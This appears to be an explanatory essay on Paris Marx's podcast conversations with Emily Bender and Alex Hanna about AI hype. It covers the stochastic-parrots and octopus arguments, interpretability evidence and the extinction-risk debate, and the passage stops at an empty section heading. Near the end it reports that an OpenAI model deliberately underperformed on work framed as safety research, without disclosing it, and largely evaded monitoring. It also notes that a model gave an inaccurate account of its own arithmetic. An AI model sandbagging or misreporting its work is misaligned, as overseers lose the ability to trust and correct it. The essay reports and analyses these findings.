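# Paris Marx's conversations with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna on AI hype

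## The host, the two guests and the conversations they recorded

Between April 2023 and May 2025, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx recorded several conversations with the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna about what systems sold as artificial intelligence can do, what their makers claim about them, and whom they harm. Most appeared on Marx's podcast, *Tech Won't Save Us*, and one appeared on the podcast that Bender and Hanna host together. Bender and Hanna are prominent critics of what they call AI hype, meaning claims about AI that exceed the evidence and serve those who sell or fund it. The first interview came less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the last came out in the same month as Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*.

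Marx wrote about transport before turning to AI. *Road to Nowhere* (2022) attacks Silicon Valley's plans for cars and cities. Its central historical claim, according to its New Books Network page, is that many of the worst features of a car-dependent society follow from particular policy decisions, often made in the interest of capital. The podcast applies the same idea to the rest of the tech industry. Marx introduces it by warning that "separating tech from politics has consequences for us all", especially the most vulnerable. In 2023 the show belonged to the Harbinger Media Network, a Canadian podcast group, and by late 2024 Marx was making it in partnership with *The Nation*, the American left-wing magazine. Listeners provide much of the show's funding.

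The speakers in these conversations already agree with each other, and the episode descriptions make that clear. The April 2023 episode is described as an account of how the tech industry uses language to "trick us into buying its narratives". Readers who want the best reply to Bender or Hanna have to look outside the recordings.

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she directs the master's programme in computational linguistics, the study of language with and for computers. In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, a July 2023 interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, she described two strands of her work. The older strand covers formal grammars for many languages and the computation of meaning, and the newer one, which she dates to late 2016 or early 2017, covers how language technology affects society. She said the two strands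 came together when companies began to present language models as machines that understand.

Hanna has degrees in computer science, mathematics and sociology, according to the biographical note to her 2025 talk *The AI Con*. She first researched social media and protest movements. In about 2017 she began studying the data sets that developers use to build AI systems and the people whose labour goes into them. She is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna* also lists her as a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley.

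Bender and Hanna met through jokes on Twitter. In 2020 Bender joined the weekly video calls of a group that included Hanna, Deborah Raji, Amandalynne Paullada and Emily Denton, and the five wrote two papers together. One, with Raji as lead author, criticizes the habit of treating a finite set of test questions as a measure of general ability. It compares such tests to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything, where Grover, of *Sesame Street*, finds a door marked "everything else" that opens onto the outside world.

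### The parrots paper, Google and DAIR

That same year Bender was writing another paper, with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's Ethical AI team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned about the costs and risks of ever larger language models, which Google was then building. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked to know who had objected and exactly what they had said, and wrote that if Google could not agree to these conditions, she would settle a leaving date after her holiday. On 2 December 2020 she announced that she no longer had a job at Google.

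Gebru says that Google fired her and that she had never resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had accepted her decision to resign. He also defended the objection to the paper, writing that it had reached internal review only a day before its deadline and ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google separately objected to a message in which Gebru had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were getting nowhere.

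The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed. Press descriptions also varied. In Bender's collection of coverage, *MIT Technology Review* refers to the paper that "forced" Gebru out, while *VentureBeat* refers to her "exit". Gebru did raise the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the day without further discussion, which looks much more like a dismissal than a resignation.

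Mitchell's case is different, though people often confuse it with Gebru's. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had been using a script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said that she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and about Gebru's firing. The paper therefore led to Mitchell's departure only indirectly, by setting off the dispute with Gebru that prompted the search. When the paper appeared in March 2021, it listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

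Gebru founded DAIR exactly a year after leaving Google, with funding from charitable foundations, to study AI outside the large technology companies. Hanna, who had worked on the same Google team, joined in early 2022.

The podcast began that August as a live stream. The five co-authors still had a group chat, where they rolled their eyes at the worst claims of the week, and Bender used it to share a long blog post, "Can machines learn how to behave?", by the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas. She proposed mocking it in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television comedy in which a man and his robot friends heckle bad films. Bender told Hendrix that she had never seen the programme, though Hanna had grown up on it. The post took them three episodes. They began releasing *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* as a podcast in 2023. The hosts usually read a company announcement,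 news story or research paper aloud and criticise it, often with a guest.

Some viewers complained that the pair should first acknowledge how impressive the technology is. Hanna told Hendrix that legions of people already celebrate it: "We don't have to celebrate it to criticize them." That is a fair account of how praise and criticism are divided, but it also means that the show, like Marx's, argues for one side without trying to weigh both.

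### What they recorded

There are five recordings.

- On 13 April 2023 Marx interviewed Bender for episode 163 of *Tech Won't Save Us*. *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent* deals with the phrase "stochastic parrot", with Elon Musk's support for a pause in AI development, and with the industry's choice of words.
- On 21 October 2024 Marx released the third episode of *Data Vampires*, a four-part series about the very large computing sites that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run. Hanna is one of five experts in Tech Won't Save Us' *Data Vampires* (2024), a 31-minute episode on why generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, sound or code) needs so much energy, how technology companies want to change the rules for counting emissions, and how institutions use AI to reduce people's power over their own lives.
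- The same day Marx was the guest on the other show. Episode 43 of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024) takes up the energy, water and climate costs of data centres, with remarks by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and a Microsoft sustainability report as its first texts.
- On 17 February 2025 Marx put out a six-minute preview of the full interview with Hanna from which *Data Vampires* had drawn. Tech Won't Save Us' *The Harms of Generative AI* is otherwise for paying supporters.
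- On 22 May 2025 Bender and Hanna appeared together, for episode 277. Marx (2025), in *Generative AI Is Not Inevitable*, lists the harms of generative AI, the ways companies keep the public invested while their promises go unmet, and what people can do to push back.

Bender and Hanna's show publishes a transcript of its episode with Marx. The *Data Vampires* episode has one too, and the podcast app Metacast offers that episode as both text and audio. Tech Won't Save Us credits Brigitte Pawliw-Fry with the transcripts. The show's notes for the April 2023 and May 2025 interviews outline the subjects. The two guests' arguments are recorded more fully in what they wrote, and in transcribed interviews they gave elsewhere, at about the same time.

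Bender's list of her media appearances, *Media*, runs to July 2026 and includes no third *Tech Won't Save Us* episode. In September 2026, Marx reran the whole series, including Hanna's episode, in *Data Vampires Redux* (Marx, 2026) to mark *Hyperscale*, a new book that grew out of the series. The only later joint appearance announced was a book tour event with Hanna in Oakland, California, listed on Marx's *Speaking* page for 8 November 2026. Both podcasts were still releasing new episodes that month.

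### How a language model produces text

Much of Bender's dispute with the industry concerns how large language models (LLMs) work. An LLM is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers call these pieces tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one splits into several, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Each token has a number, and the program works on the numbers.

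Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves at". Here are some invented probabilities, for a toy model that knows only three possible continuations (a real one spreads its probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens or more):

| Next token | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| noon | 0.5 |
| dawn | 0.3 |
| six | 0.2 |

The software now draws one token at random according to these odds. Half the time it gets "noon". It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a full stop has probability 0.6 after "noon", then "noon." has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

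Developers can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of "noon" then rises to about 0.66, and that of "six" falls to about 0.11. At a temperature close to zero, the software picks the most likely token practically every time.

Nothing in the procedure so far looks up a timetable. If the ferry in fact leaves at six, the toy model is right one time in five, and lowering the temperature makes it wrong more often. (Many products now deal with this by running a search and pasting the results into the text that the model works from. That changes the odds. The drawing of tokens stays the same.)

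The probabilities come from training. An LLM contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. The training software takes a stretch of real text, has the program compute probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to that token. If the next token was "dawn" and the program gave it a probability of 0.3, the penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The software then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. If "dawn" gets 0.4 the next time, the penalty drops to about 0.92. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode spelling, grammar and many regularities in what people write about the world. The arithmetic alone does not settle whether any of that deserves to be called understanding.

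A model at this stage continues text rather than answering questions. Given "When does the ferry leave?", it may well produce another question, because many web pages list questions together. Developers therefore train it further, first by having it imitate example answers written by people. Then they have it produce several answers to the same request and ask human raters which they prefer. A rater might prefer "I don't have the timetable, but the operator's website will" to a confident "noon". The developers use many such choices to train a second program to predict what raters will like, and they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with that program. This can reward wrong answers, because people sometimes approve of them.

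The remaining kind of training needs no rater because it uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests to pass. For 17 × 24, the model might produce a hundred worked attempts, and the software raises the probability of the sequences that ended in 408. The score depends on whether the result is right, not on how closely the working resembles anything in the original text collection. OpenAI's published description of ChatGPT, the system that Bender and Marx discussed in April 2023, covers imitation and human ratings. Training on checkable tasks became prominent with the company's o1 model in September 2024, between the first of Marx's interviews and the last.

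## April 2023: Bender on whether ChatGPT understands language

Marx called the first interview *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent*. The Tech Won't Save Us notes link to the two papers behind that title, the parrots paper and an earlier one, from 2020, listed as the "Octopus Paper". Bender objects to the word "intelligent" itself. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a *New York Magazine* profile published six weeks before the episode, Weil (2023) reports that Bender thinks the idea of intelligence has a white-supremacist history and asks which definition people have in mind. Bender likes a former Italian member of parliament's replacement for "AI", "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", because people would then have to ask whether a SALAMI can write a novel. In the two papers, though, she and her co-authors make a narrower argument about language, much of which can be checked.

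### The octopus and the bear

The octopus paper came out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 about whether a program could learn what language means from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, answered that it could not. (NLU is natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany.)

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English at first and can never see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

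Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mostly social and a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know which objects "coconut" and "rope" refer to. But B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages that looked like this one, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think O fails here, and that A would notice the deception if she had time.

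Their definitions explain why. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth or hands. Communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve, and it concerns something outside language, which can be abstract, like a bank account. Meaning is the relation between the two, written M ⊆ E × I. It is a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to evoke. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.

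They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same on every occasion. "It's cold in here" conventionally describes the temperature. A guest who says it while looking at an open window intends to get the window shut, and the host infers this from what she knows about guests and windows.

On these definitions, a learner who gets only text is looking at a table with two columns, one of them blank. More rows do not fill in the blank column, which is why Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant. They make the same point with a hypothetical model that is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but is never shown what any of them does when it runs. They write that asking this model for a program's output would be a ridiculous test, since it has seen only the code.

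Bender and Koller also ran informal trials. In December 2019 they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, then a leading language model from OpenAI. The output was, "You're not going to get away with this!" They tried again with a prompt in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and printed the first five continuations without selecting among them. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. A third was only the hashtag #YouCanDoIt. For "Three plus five equals", the five continuations gave seven, six, no number, ten and five. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM".

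Their argument covers only "pure" systems, meaning those trained entirely to predict text. They grant that photographs, records of which conversations succeeded, or labels marking that one sentence follows from another could supply some of what is missing. After colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes tests pairing inputs with correct outputs, they also accepted that a learner equipped to recognise those tests would have partial grounding, meaning a link between the symbols and what they are about. ChatGPT had already been trained on human ratings when Marx and Bender discussed it, and developers have since added images and tasks with checkable answers. The octopus therefore represents GPT-2 well, the ChatGPT of April 2023 less well, and the leading models of 2026 poorly.

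### Why readers imagine a mind

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* moves the argument from what a model can learn to what it produces. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. A stochastic parrot is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how they combine, but "without any reference to meaning". Bender and her co-authors add that no communicative intent lies behind the output, and that the system produces it without "any model of the world" or of what the reader is thinking.

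They argue that ChatGPT's text reads well because readers supply the meaning. People interpret language by imagining whoever produced it, including that person's beliefs and the knowledge they share. They do this even when reading a book by someone they will never meet, and they cannot easily stop. In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024), Bender said that about the only way to see a familiar word as mere form is to repeat it until it stops seeming meaningful. A ChatGPT user has to imagine a mind to make sense of the reply and then remember that no mind is there, a step Bender called "difficult."

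The classic example is ELIZA, the first chatbot, which MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It applied fixed rules to keywords. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, so a mention of someone's mother could trigger a request to hear more about the family. The program did no learning, and Weizenbaum could point to the rule behind every reply, but people still confided in it. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. According to Weil, he regretted the program for most of the rest of his life.

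ELIZA shows that a fluent, apt reply is weak evidence of understanding, but not that every program with fluent replies understands as little as ELIZA did. Finding out whether ELIZA understood language required examining how it worked, and the same is true of its successors.

The habit also causes practical harm, because mistakes in fluent text are hard to notice. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* recounts how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Nobody had meant those words or was answerable for them. Bender and her co-authors object to synthetic text, their name for what these models produce, in large part because of this lack of accountability.

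The phrase caught on in ways Bender disliked. Four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people who talk like this want so badly for the models to be intelligent that they lower their estimate of human beings to match. She may be right about the motive, but whether people and models have anything in common here depends on what the models do, and "parrot" conflates three claims about that: that the models lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, that they contain no model of the world, and that they cannot do work that takes understanding. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and the evidence now points to different answers for different claims.

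### Does the output mean anything?

The best-known philosophical reply is *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the Google DeepMind researcher Felix Hill. They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. Many meaningful terms, such as "justice", refer to nothing one could point at, and "perpetual motion machine" names something that cannot exist.

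Even ordinary objects can be hard to define by their physical features. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only online. It is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its connections with "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Text is full of evidence about such connections because people with those concepts wrote it.

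Piantadosi and Hill think that the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut". It lacks the part about what coconuts look like, much as people once had part of the meaning of "water" without knowing that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. They do not claim that language models have all of human meaning, and they expect that senses and the ability to act would give the models more of it.

Bender and Koller had answered an earlier form of this reply in their own paper. Relations among words, or among a network's internal states, are in their view only more structure on the side of form. To call that meaning "ignores a core function of language, which is to convey communicative intents". Bender held to this in July 2022, when a conference put her on a panel with Christopher Manning of Stanford, who holds that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. She described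 language as at least two people working together, attending to the same thing, to agree on what one of them was communicating. When Weil asked Manning to define meaning, he said: "Honestly, I think that's difficult." (Weil also notes that Manning is a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI.)

Some philosophers go further than Bender. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if the right kind of intention lies behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. The argument is meant to hold against conceptual role theory as well, but the paper allows that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an opposing proposal by Mandelkern and Linzen, that a model might inherit the ability to refer to things from the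 community whose writing it learned from. Similarly, most people who talk about the Andromeda galaxy have never seen it, but they can refer to it because they belong to a community that uses the name. The survey also cites a 2022 poll in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Bender's claim still holds here under her definition of meaning. If meaning requires an intent, and the training data contain only form, then a program can learn only from form. But the claim cannot be used to predict failures, as one passage in the octopus paper shows. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict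 their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their position is consistent, but it means that almost nothing a program does could count as evidence against it. The claim that a program has no access to meaning is therefore no reason to expect it to get the next task wrong.

### Is there a model of the world inside?

This claim is about what happens inside the program, which researchers can now partly observe. An early test used the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could then read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to encode a different position, the model's predictions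 shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. Like the octopus in Bender's thought experiment, the model had only form to learn from, but it had in effect worked out the board.

Othello is a tiny world. For a commercial model, the main evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied their own company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthen or weaken which others. They then turned groups of features up or down in the real model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

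In one test, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that it produced the answer partly in two steps: features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, as might be expected if the model had stored the sentence with its ending.

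They also looked at rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and they shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a word they had chosen at that point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The model still outputs one token at a time, but "haphazardly" is the wrong word for how it chooses them.

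Arithmetic offers the clearest comparison with the octopus paper. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another computes that the sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 ends in 5. Together they yield 95. The same 6-plus-9 feature also appeared in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a reference to the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model get from volume 36 to the year of publication, 1995, and replacing it with a 9-plus-9 feature changed the model's answer to 1998.

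This evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes. They found planned rhymes in only about half the poems. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as a schoolchild would, which does not match the method they had found inside it. The written explanation imitated people's explanations. That is pretty much what Bender would expect, and it is a good reason not to take a chatbot's account of itself at face value.

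Still, a few sound cases are enough to refute the claim that these systems work without "any model of the world", because it rules out any such model. The systems do contain models of the world, though these are partial and in places odd. Someone could reply that a Texas feature is itself only a pattern in form, but that goes back to the question of what to call meaning and doesn't make the claim true.

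### Can it do work that takes understanding?

In 2020 there were good reasons to doubt test scores. Bender and Koller cite a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT, a Google language model, had done surprisingly well. When other researchers added examples that negated part of each original, telltale words no longer gave the answer away, and BERT's score fell to chance level. *Stochastic Parrots* describes models that "cheat" their way through tests of understanding. In a January 2022 question session, Bender said that models fit closely to details of their training data that people would consider unimportant, and that this produces "shortcuts and cheats". Lynch's write-up of the session, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2022), borrows the paper's title.

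The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. In May 2020, some weeks before the octopus paper's conference, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% on their test of two-digit addition. Like GPT-2, it was purely a language model, but it was far larger.

By 2026 the comparison had become lopsided. In July, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to NDTV. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it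 with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge shares the credit with Claude, and describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

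Telltale words can't explain either result. A model could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because the data contained none. Bender's side also can't easily dismiss mathematics as the manipulation of form alone, since Bender and Koller themselves treat arithmetic as an external world that a reader has to connect the words to.

I think Bender and Koller made a mistake in one step of their 2020 argument. They considered whether O could keep giving good answers without learning meaning, and replied that people always have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But a learner can also pick up a procedure. For example, the features a model uses to add 36 and 59 combine a small table of digits with a rough estimate, so they also work for sums that are new to the model.

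The newest systems are trained on checkable problems, which is close to the partial grounding that Bender and Koller allowed for, so the 2026 results don't change how the argument about pure language models stood after GPT-3. But they rule out using that argument to say what today's products cannot do. Bender still presents it in its original form. The slides for a lecture by Bender (2025) describe language models, "GPT-3 et al", as systems trained on string prediction whose "only input is form". That description was accurate for GPT-3, but it leaves out the training that produces what companies now call reasoning models.

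Her criticism of benchmarks has held up better. In the Carnegie Council interview, she used Timnit Gebru's phrase "everything machines" for chatbots that companies sell for no particular purpose. She argued that nobody can test how good a system is at everything, so people should ask what task they are automating, what the input and output are, how the system was evaluated, and who gets hurt when it fails. The Riemann proof easily meets these criteria, because the task is definite and a checker would reject a faulty proof. A chatbot that summarises a patient's notes has no such checker, and a hospital cannot learn from a perfect Olympiad score how often the summaries will be wrong.

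## 2023 to early 2025: extinction risk, data centres and present harms

Three weeks before Bender's first interview with Marx, her best-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, became part of a public argument about human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. The letter's first sentence contains a warning of "profound risks" from "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and Bender's paper is the first work cited in its footnote.

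In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of their podcast, Hanna and Bender (2023) went through the letter's footnotes. Bender said that her paper was about language models, not human-competitive intelligence. The letter cites only a Microsoft paper and OpenAI's own technical report for its claim that AI now competes with people at general tasks. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the letter to Reuters by saying that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Bender and her co-authors don't endorse the sentence, so the citation was a mistake by Tegmark's standard.

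The four listed authors, Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's demands, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the dangers they put first: companies exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrating in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's talk of society needing time to "adapt", writing that AI development is not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

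That last objection is the best part of the reply. The letter ends with the prospect of a "flourishing future with AI", and a six-month pause would delay that future without addressing whether people want it.

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of ignoring present harms on the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as "deeply concerning", and lists laws against them that the institute had supported. The letter calls for legal liability for harm that AI causes, but doesn't mention discrimination, the people who label data, or the artists whose work companies copied.

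Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher in the same footnote, held a position between the two camps. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which she wrote with Bucknall, had argued that today's systems can worsen other threats to humanity without becoming any smarter. She told Reuters that AI could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war long before it reached human level.

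### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a second warning. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others signed it.

Hanna and Bender answered in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which cites wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of wages. They argue that talk of extinction leads regulators to focus on imaginary scenarios and lets companies get away with "toothless" voluntary promises. Marx likewise says in *Data Vampires* that industry figures use such scenarios to sidetrack discussions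 of regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cites Hanna and Bender's essay as a source of the claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. All participants then rated various harms.

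Here are the main effects of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
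| The same | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| The same | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How much immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The drop of 0.42 in the second study is what Hanna and Bender would predict, but it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So reading extinction stories doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms, at least in the minutes afterwards.

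But people, and certainly legislatures, can rate two problems as serious and still have time for only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

There is only looser evidence about lawmakers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuild the distraction argument premise by premise and find it largely unsupported. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) They note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also think ChatGPT's success explains the rush of investment better than talk of doom does. The bills and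 the order show that politicians can deal with present harms while others worry about extinction, but not how much more politicians would have done without that worry. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be some trade-offs.

Hanna said in April 2023 that such warnings suit the business of the people who make them, naming "your Musks" and "your Altmans". She had a point about Musk, who launched his own AI company that year, although Tegmark says Musk had no part in drafting the pause letter. Altman didn't sign that letter, but he did sign the May statement, and a chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

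This account does not fit everyone who warns of catastrophe. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Tegmark signed it, and the centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Calling a company unsafe just before it sells shares to the public is not a way to promote it. Some insiders still urge caution too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

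The line between imaginary future dangers and real present ones has also moved since 2023. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some work when the prompt framed it as safety research, and that the model did not disclose this. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items under that framing, against about 16% when the work was framed as making AI more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The company's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers could not find the exact cause. Bender would presumably object to "covert" because it suggests a mind with something to hide. But the six-point gap does not depend on that word, and it is a fault in an existing product that its maker did not intend and could not fully explain. The fault is far less serious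 than extinction, but people worried about extinction have been trying to study this kind of failure.

### Marx on longtermism

Marx covers these ideas most fully in the last episode of *Data Vampires*, in which neither Bender nor Hanna speaks. His main guest on the subject is the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic and former supporter of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

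Torres describes a particularly ambitious version, which holds that if value adds up across people, a future with more happy people is better. A planet turned into a giant computer could run far more digital people than it could support biological ones, so the best future would have trillions of digital people living in simulations across the universe. Tech Won't Save Us connects this to Musk's and Altman's hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Marx argues that it gives billionaires a moral excuse to spend fortunes on AGI and space while people go hungry, and to build data centres regardless of the harm to people living nearby. The journalist Julia Black adds that she repeatedly asked Altman in an interview how AI would change life for an average American, and that he couldn't picture it.

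Black's story reveals something about Altman, but longtermism adds little to the better explanation of data centres that Marx has already given. In the previous episode, the economist Cecilia Rikap describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google invest in AI start-ups that depend on their computing services, and gain customers and influence as other companies adopt AI. Microsoft would want those customers whether or not anyone there was a longtermist.

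Marx also groups together people who oppose each other. He presents the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as part of the same outlook and quotes "sustainability" and "tech ethics" from its list of enemies, but leaves out the first item, "existential risk". Andreessen wants technology to advance faster and regards people who fear extinction as an obstacle. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone alive today.

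### Nursing, legal help and borders

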